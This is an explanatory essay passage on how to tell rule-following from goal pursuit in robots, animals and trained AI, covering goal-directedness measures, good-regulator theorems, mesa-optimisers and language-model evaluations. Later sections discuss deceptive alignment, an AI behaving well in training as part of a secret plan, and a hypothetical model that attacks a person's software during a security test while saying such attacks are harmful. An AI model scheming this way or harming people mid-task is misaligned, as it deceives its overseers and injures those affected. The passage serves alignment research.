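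An observer can also attribute any goal to the robot by assuming that it has false beliefs. For instance, the robot might want to protect blue objects and believe that lasers are good for them. The usual defence is to give complicated hypotheses a lower starting probability. That is reasonable, but the observer then prefers "script" to "mistaken minimiser" because of their own assumptions, not because of anything the robot did.

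### Measuring how goal-directed something is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it has a certain goal. They express the goal as a utility function, *U*, and compare the system's actual behaviour, π, with the behaviour we would expect from agents that pursue *U* with varying success. For each level of success, they choose the behaviour that is otherwise as random as possible, so that they don't assume anything more than the goal. The measure is:

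MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*D* | *o*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *D* is a decision, *o* is what the system observes before making it, *n* is the number of options, and π′ is one of the behaviours expected from the goal. The sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The name stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

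One of their examples is a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese, and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. If *U* is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction based on the goal is also 80 per cent, so the calculation is:

- prediction from the goal: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50
- random guess: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. Any system would also score 0 when measured against an outcome it can't affect.

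To apply this to the blue-shooting robot, suppose it has three options: fire at something blue, fire at something grey, or hold fire. Let *U* be 1 if the blue disappears and 0 if it stays. In a room with a blue box and a grey box, the robot always fires at the blue box and gets the maximum score, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. In the hologram room, the robot never fires at the grey projector, which is the only way to remove the blue. The best prediction is then an even split between the two options that leave the blue in place, and the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) ≈ 0.41.

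That score is positive because the measure scores reliably avoiding a goal the same as reliably pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign when a system does worse than chance, which would give −0.41. The robot's score would then fall from the highest possible in one room to below zero in the other, although its program is the same in both. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because their measure covers only the situations in which somebody has observed the system. Wei Dai's grid robot would get the same two scores, although it is trying to remove blue both times.

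If the goal *U* could depend on the robot's own actions, any completely predictable program would get a perfect score for wanting to act exactly as it does. Saying that the robot's goal is to shoot at whatever it sees as blue has the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's actions out of the goal.

When they don't know the goal, they search for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. They tested this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the actual goal fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and the search found a narrower goal that rewarded only those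 squares.

Some goals don't fit this kind of search at all. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that rewards attached to single situations can't express every preference about how to behave. For example, suppose that somebody wants to turn the same way at two junctions and doesn't care whether it is left or right. If *L*₁ is the reward for turning left at the first junction, and so on, both consistent routes must beat both mixed ones. But the totals are equal:

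(*L*₁ + *L*₂) + (*R*₁ + *R*₂) = (*L*₁ + *R*₂) + (*R*₁ + *L*₂)

So no set of rewards can do it. If this person turned left twice, someone searching only among such rewards would conclude that the person liked turning left.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved roughly that anything that reliably achieves a result must contain a model of its surroundings. They concluded that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently. If the general claim were true, successful behaviour would be evidence of representation, and we would have less need to look inside.

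In their set-up, a system is in some state *s*, a regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome. The best regulators are those that make the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that one of the best regulators sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could choose the response with the more common outcome more often, which would make the outcomes less varied.
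3. That is impossible if it is already one of the best, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome.
4. We can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the others without affecting the outcomes. The response of this simplified regulator depends only on the state, so *r* = *h*(*s*).

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because the function *h* maps the system's states to the regulator's responses. They admit that the theorem doesn't cover regulators that are more complicated than necessary. For example, a controller that chooses at random between two identical coolers regulates a building's temperature perfectly well, but its response isn't a function of the system's state.

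John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out more serious weaknesses. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. It also counts almost anything as a model, including a regulator that copies the system's state as its response. The measure of success is odd too, since a heater that kept a house at exactly 45 degrees would be among the best possible regulators. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition includes systems that don't use one. In Thobani's view, a real model must make predictions the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

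Wentworth also proved a stronger version, in which the regulator really does have to store a model. It has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. It gets some information early and has to remember it until later.
3. It stores as little as it can.
4. Later information can present it with many different problems, so that any difference in what it learned earlier might affect some decision.

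A sailor who reads a weather forecast in harbour may later have to choose a sail, a route or a place to shelter. If any detail of the forecast could matter to one of these choices, she has to remember how likely each kind of weather is. *E. coli* doesn't meet the fourth condition, because its chemotaxis pathway only affects when the cell tumbles. It can manage with a rough record of recent concentration, and the theorem gives no reason to expect more.

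### Beliefs in a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues' *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) proves a theorem about how an observer can interpret a regulator, not about what is stored inside it. The theorem applies to every successful regulator, whereas a related result in Baltieri and colleagues' *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) requires the regulator to observe everything it controls. The observer first decides which combinations of regulator and environment states count as good. The regulator succeeds if there is some set of good combinations that the two never leave once they enter it. When the regulator is in a given state, the observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set.

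For example, suppose that a room gets one degree warmer each minute with the heater on and one degree cooler with it off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees, turns it on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. Temperatures from 19 to 21 count as good. Starting at 19 with the heater on, the room goes through four combinations and then repeats them:

on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

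A thermostat's heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so we can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 when the heater is on. When the heater is off, it "believes" the room is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs also change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 and left the heater on for a minute would expect 20 or 21. If they then read 21, they would rule out 20. The thermostat's belief instead becomes "20 or 21", which is less precise but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator's beliefs to lose detail in this way, as long as they don't rule out the truth. They prove that a successful regulator can always be interpreted this way, and that its goal is met in every situation it "believes" possible.

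The beliefs can also be false. When a reading lamp warms the sensor and the room gets cold, we can say that the thermostat still believes the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to have beliefs that fit a different environment from the one it is in. This is a natural way to describe an insect that turns its back to a lamp as if the lamp were the sky.

But the theorem can't show that an agent represents its goal in Okasha's sense, because the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is supposed to be doing it. For an organism, Virgo and colleagues say the goal may be a fiction standing in for what a biologist knows or suspects about its evolution. The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer has to give it a single unchanging belief that the door is in one of the positions it is supposed to be in.

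Virgo and colleagues accept that this interpretation is trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The thermostat is a slightly less trivial case than the doorstop, since it switches between two beliefs. They think many systems fall somewhere between the doorstop and the detective, but they don't yet have a way to measure how trivial an interpretation is. Until somebody develops one, we can't use the theorem to judge how seriously to take the beliefs we might attribute to a digger wasp.

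## Rules and goals in trained AI systems

The blue-shooting robot's program is five steps long, so anybody can read it and see that nothing in it represents a world without blue. Nobody can read a modern AI model that way, because it consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusted little by little. No person chose the rules that those weights encode. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, want to know whether a model follows rules or pursues a goal. The difference matters most in situations its training didn't cover. A rule applied in the wrong place may achieve nothing, like a shot at a hologram, but a system with the wrong goal may find new ways to achieve it.

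### What training leaves behind

Suppose that engineers train a robot to shoot blue objects instead of writing its loop by hand. When a blue object is in view, the robot fires with probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

The weight *w* starts at 0, so *p* starts at 0.5. After each shot at something blue, the engineers give a reward, *r*, of 1, and a standard learning rule changes the weight by:

Δ*w* = *r*(1 − *p*)

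The first rewarded shot raises *w* to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62. The second raises them to 0.88 and 0.71, and after many more rewarded shots the robot fires almost every time. The reward appears only in the second formula, which the engineers stop using when training ends. The first formula, which uses the weight *w*, still controls the laser.

Natural selection shaped the cricket's circuit in a similar way, favouring whatever worked without storing the reason in the cricket. This is why alignment writers compare trained systems with adaptation-executers. A large network might still learn to represent its reward, or something close to it, if that helped it score well. But we can't tell from a high score alone whether it did.

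### Optimised, or optimising

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this comparison an influential form. It distinguished a system's purpose, meaning what it is optimised for, from its goal, meaning what the system itself optimises for. Every trained system has a purpose, but it has a goal only if it is an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

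A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Training makes most image classifiers accurate, but they likewise don't compare possible answers against an objective. A network that predicted the results of several plans and chose the best would be an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser because it sits one level below the training process, and they took the Greek prefix "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Alexander, who invented the blue-shooting robot, later explained the idea to general readers in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

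A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its trainers used. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward in those mazes, so training can't favour either objective. The table adds a simple rule to their example and shows how the door-seeker, the red-seeker and the rule-follower would each behave in a maze with a blue door and a red vase.

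| System | Training maze | New maze | New maze, with a wall in front of the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule "face red and move forward" | Reaches the red door | Reaches the vase | Pushes against the wall |
| Searches for a route to something red | Reaches the red door | Reaches the vase | Goes round to the vase |
| Searches for a route to a door | Reaches the red door | Reaches the blue door | Reaches the blue door |

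Changing the colours shows which target the behaviour tracks, and adding a wall helps to show whether a simple rule produces it. But a longer rule, such as one for following walls, could also get the system around the wall to the vase. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treated being an optimiser as a fact about a system's internal structure, which observers can't determine from its behaviour.

It is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for behaviour that consistently aims at one thing. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's remark that many people are goal-directed although no goal "baked into the brain" selects their actions. The fruit fly has goal neurons that represent a direction and help to steer toward it, but nothing in the steering circuit compares possible routes, so a fly can represent a goal without being an optimiser.

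### A utility function for a twitching robot

Some alignment writers hoped to learn about the goals of very intelligent systems without looking inside them. They started from coherence arguments, which show what is wrong with inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. After three trades they have tea again and are three pence poorer. An agent whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions avoids such losses, and mathematicians have proved that it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This result alone does not show that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue a goal.

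Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, blocked this step with a simple construction. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

For any system, we can define a utility function that gives one point for each step at which the system does what it actually does. Over ten steps the system scores 10, and one that behaved differently would score less. Even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. But it isn't trying to keep twitching, and it wouldn't collect spare parts in case its motor failed. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, learning that a system maximises one doesn't tell us what it will do.

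Shah argued only against inferring goals from intelligence. People might still build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, and training might produce them because it rewards results. An AI that kept paying to trade drinks in a circle would score badly in most training, so its trainers would probably end up with something else. That is a good argument, but it relies on facts about how people train AI, which the coherence theorems don't supply. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that coherence still pushes systems toward having goals, even if it doesn't logically require them.

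### Simplicity and competence

Shah's utility function has to list everything the system does, which makes it useless for prediction. Ronny Fernandez's reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, builds on this point. If you had to write a short program that predicts the twitching robot, you could write one that prints "twitch" over and over. You could also write one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the movement that maximises the robot's utility function, but it would be much longer and would predict nothing extra.

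Assuming that a chess program wants to win usually makes its moves easier to predict, as the same assumption did with Alexander's opponent in *Civilization IV*. Fernandez proposed that a system's behaviour is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts the behaviour treats the system as maximising utility. Dennett's intentional stance and Orseau and colleagues' calculation use much the same test.

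Shah replied that the test would count too many things as goal-directed. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, and nobody should worry that laptops will take over. Fernandez's comparison of program lengths partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on what a laptop's owner understands. But a reader pointed out that to check whether a goal predicts an advanced AI's behaviour well, we would first have to work out how the AI behaves, and by then we could answer directly whether it would deceive us.

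The more situations a system handles well, the stronger the case for saying it has a goal, because a list of rules describing its behaviour would have to be longer. Suppose a delivery robot has to cope with 30 kinds of obstacle, each of which may be present or absent. A script with a separate response for each combination would need 2³⁰ lines, or about a billion. If the robot succeeds in combinations that nobody trained it on, "it is trying to reach the address" is a much shorter explanation than the list. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* cites Shah's example of playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, in which Shah can predict that Carlsen will win but not which moves he will make.

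Sometimes a short rule works in every combination of circumstances, as a thermostat's does for every kind of draught. Success in many circumstances is then no more evidence of a goal than of a rule. A system may also be competent at only one thing, so we can't infer from how it plays chess what it would do in other settings.

### Clean and messy goals

A trained network may combine rules and goals, though these arguments tend to treat them as two alternative designs. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes two ways in which an AI might be goal-directed. In the clean version, the goal is separate from the machinery for planning and predicting, which works toward whatever the goal happens to be. Changing the goal would redirect the same machinery, as Mussells Pires and colleagues redirected flies with a laser. In the messy version, the system's apparent aims come from a tangle of habits,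 impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and its goals can't be cleanly separated from its beliefs and skills.

Carlsmith compared messy goal-directedness with what Hofstadter called "sphexish" behaviour. He thought of it as a matter of degree, with people somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do a task they have never tried, but may also reach for a cookie without deciding to when they walk past the jar. Rules of thumb can work better than explicit planning. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in another market.

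In a messy system, where goals and skills are mixed together, changing the goal may also change how well the system performs. Carlsmith imagined two equally strong and intelligent applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a tender-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to give the wages to charity, and Fred loves the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, however hard he tried, because his compassion would affect how he handled the animals. Such an AI might have the same difficulty if it behaved well in training only as part of a secret plan.

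Such a plan would also require the AI to work out that behaving well helps it now, and to stop later. Carlsmith doubted that every model with a high training score can do this. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, adapts to many situations but is brittle in others. Most of Carlsmith's report assumes that advanced systems will pursue goals competently in new situations, but he named confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways for alignment research as a whole to go wrong.

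### When success requires a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some kinds of competence reveal something about a system's contents. They considered an agent that receives a goal as an instruction. The goal can have many steps, such as reaching one place, then another, then pressing a button. Roughly, the theorem states that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals with many steps, its choices contain an accurate model of how its surroundings respond to its actions.

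It has several conditions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The chances of moving between states don't change over time.
3. The agent sees the whole state of the environment and has at least two actions.
4. It never chooses at random.
5. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

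The proof works by giving the agent choices between two goals. Suppose that a stuck door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and that we don't know this. We tell the agent to do one of two things. It can press button A and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most *k* times. Or it can press button B and push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses the button for the likelier result:

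- *k* = 6: at most 6 openings has a probability of 0.35, so it presses B.
- *k* = 7: at most 7 openings has a probability of 0.62, so it presses A.

The switch at 7 tells us that the door opens about 7 times in 10, although we never watched it open. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model. If *P* is the true probability of some result, the error in the estimate is at most:

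√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.075 for depth 101 and 0.024 for depth 1,001. Rare events are harder to recover. If *P* is 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be nearly 0.005, almost five times *P*, so the agent may meet the conditions while containing almost no information about that event.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the fifth condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

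The theorem does not apply to agents that need to plan only one step ahead. If every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent's choices don't usefully narrow down any of the probabilities. Its preference for one button over another may show that the first is at least as likely to work, but both probabilities could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions, extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. The latter must still learn about their surroundings if *δ* is below one half, because they then favour the likelier goal often enough for their preference to show.

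### What the theorem means for scripts

Richens and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with what Brooks's robots did, although they present it as a challenge to his view that the world is its own best model. The theorem doesn't apply to Herbert, which had one errand and couldn't be given another, or to the blue-shooting robot, which takes no instructions. It does rule out a general-purpose Herbert that could carry out almost any long errand in a building while its rules contained hardly any information about the building.

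The theorem proved by Richens and colleagues does not rule out a very large script. If a book gave directions from every station on a railway to every other station, somebody could draw the whole railway map from it, although no page contained a map. Similarly, a list with a response for every goal and every situation would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, even if the agent only looked up one line at a time. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy (its complete set of responses), but don't show that the agent uses it to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows.

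Nor does the theorem tell us which goal an agent has. Richens and colleagues set out three quantities, any two of which can help to determine the third:

- A goal and a world model determine what to do, which is planning.
- Behaviour and a world model help to reveal a goal, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning.
- Behaviour and a set of known goals reveal a world model, which is what the theorem adds.

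Using the third requires knowing the goals already. The agent in the proof tries to make the door open often or rarely, depending on its instructions, and the same model works for both. Its current instruction is arguably a goal representation, since it stands for a target and changing it changes where the agent goes. But if a trained AI had lasting aims of its own beyond its instructions, an accurate model of the world would help it achieve them, and we could not tell from the model what they were.

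### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Large language models, which produce text and can act through written commands, are an obvious case to test, because people give them goals in words. A failed task is hard to interpret, though, since the model may have lacked either the ability or the inclination. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring a model's abilities on small tasks and then checking whether it used them in a larger one. Their measure is:

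(actual result − random result) / (result expected from its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 centimetres, and a model with its measured abilities should reach 17. If it reaches 16.5, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A weak model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each reading was typically off by 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, but averaging 16 readings reduces the typical error to 0.2 centimetres. Most models estimated heights fairly well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when it was one part of building a tower. In other tasks, they had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random errors changed their actions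 or passages from Wikipedia interrupted them.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

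A high score shows that a model uses its abilities for the task, but not why. Everitt and colleagues noticed this problem in another of their measures, the number of times a model chose to remeasure the same block. Ten measurements could mean that the model was being careful or that it was stuck repeating its last output. The persistence of Fabre's wasp, which went down into her burrow forty times, is ambiguous in the same way.

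### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, move through small grids toward a marked square. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right corner.

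They then added keys to some grids. In one version, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked its way, and it reached the goal every time. In the next version there was no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that didn't follow the best route to the goal, 75 per cent went toward the key.

This is a good perturbation test, because "collect keys" and "reach the goal" require the same actions only when there is a locked door. The result fits Carlsmith's messy picture. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but something about keys also diverted it. It might have learned from other text that keys in games are usually worth having, though here the prompt had explained what the key was for.

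In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily explain that difference.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that estimate a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location, as well as several of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly matched these maps. After the model had written out its reasoning, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

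The prompt gave the model the whole grid, so finding the goal's location inside the model shows that it kept this information, but not that the stored location steers it. Mussells Pires and colleagues settled the same doubt about flies by moving the goal signal. The equivalent test here would be to change the stored goal location without changing the prompt and see whether the model headed for the new square. Arghal and colleagues mention similar work on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. That model's representation of the board affected its moves, but it represented the board position rather than a goal.

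### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither kind of test can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main objection to behavioural tests is that we can always describe a goal in finer detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want it now or be willing to wait. The problem gets harder when there are other agents. If one mouse watches another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become too long to carry out.

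A goal may not have to be stored inside the agent. A mouse might learn to find cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Two systems could also pursue the same goal through completely different internal mechanisms, so a probe that detects the goal in one might fail on the other.

To support this last point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether another program could identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The networks sorted points into groups and never acted to bring anything about, so their tasks can hardly be called goals. The program also had only the raw weights to work from, and many different sets of weights can perform the same task. Arghal and colleagues' probes instead used a network's activity while it was working,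 and they recovered information about its target.

The point about finer descriptions is harder to answer, but some questions about goals still have factual answers. We may never be able to say whether the agent in the red-door maze wants "something red" or "something red that is nearby", but we can find out whether it goes to the blue door or the red vase, and that may be all its trainers need to know. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measurements can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend watching AI systems in realistic simulations, where researchers can see what behaviour emerges without first deciding what the systems want.

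### What a model says and what it does

Language models and people are the only agents discussed so far that can answer questions about their aims. Researchers also read the reasoning that models write before acting. Rajcic and Søgaard cite studies in which this reasoning included goals that departed from the model's instructions, but note that the results depend heavily on the judgement of the people who read it.

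A model's answers may also not match its behaviour. Suppose a model attacks someone's software project during a security test. Researchers replay the situation and tell the model that its target is a real person who has nothing to do with the test, but it still attacks. When they ask it separately about such an attack, it answers that attacking would be harmful.

This imaginary model's answer doesn't match its actions, just as the side module's output didn't match what the blue-shooting robot did. But the module had no connection to the laser, whereas in a language model the same weights produce both the answer and the attack. The model might contain the information that attacking is harmful without using it in the middle of a task. It might also doubt that the person is real, and then its answer and its actions could both fit the same aim. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could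 use probes to check whether the model registers the harm while it is attacking, then strengthen that signal to see whether the attacks stop.
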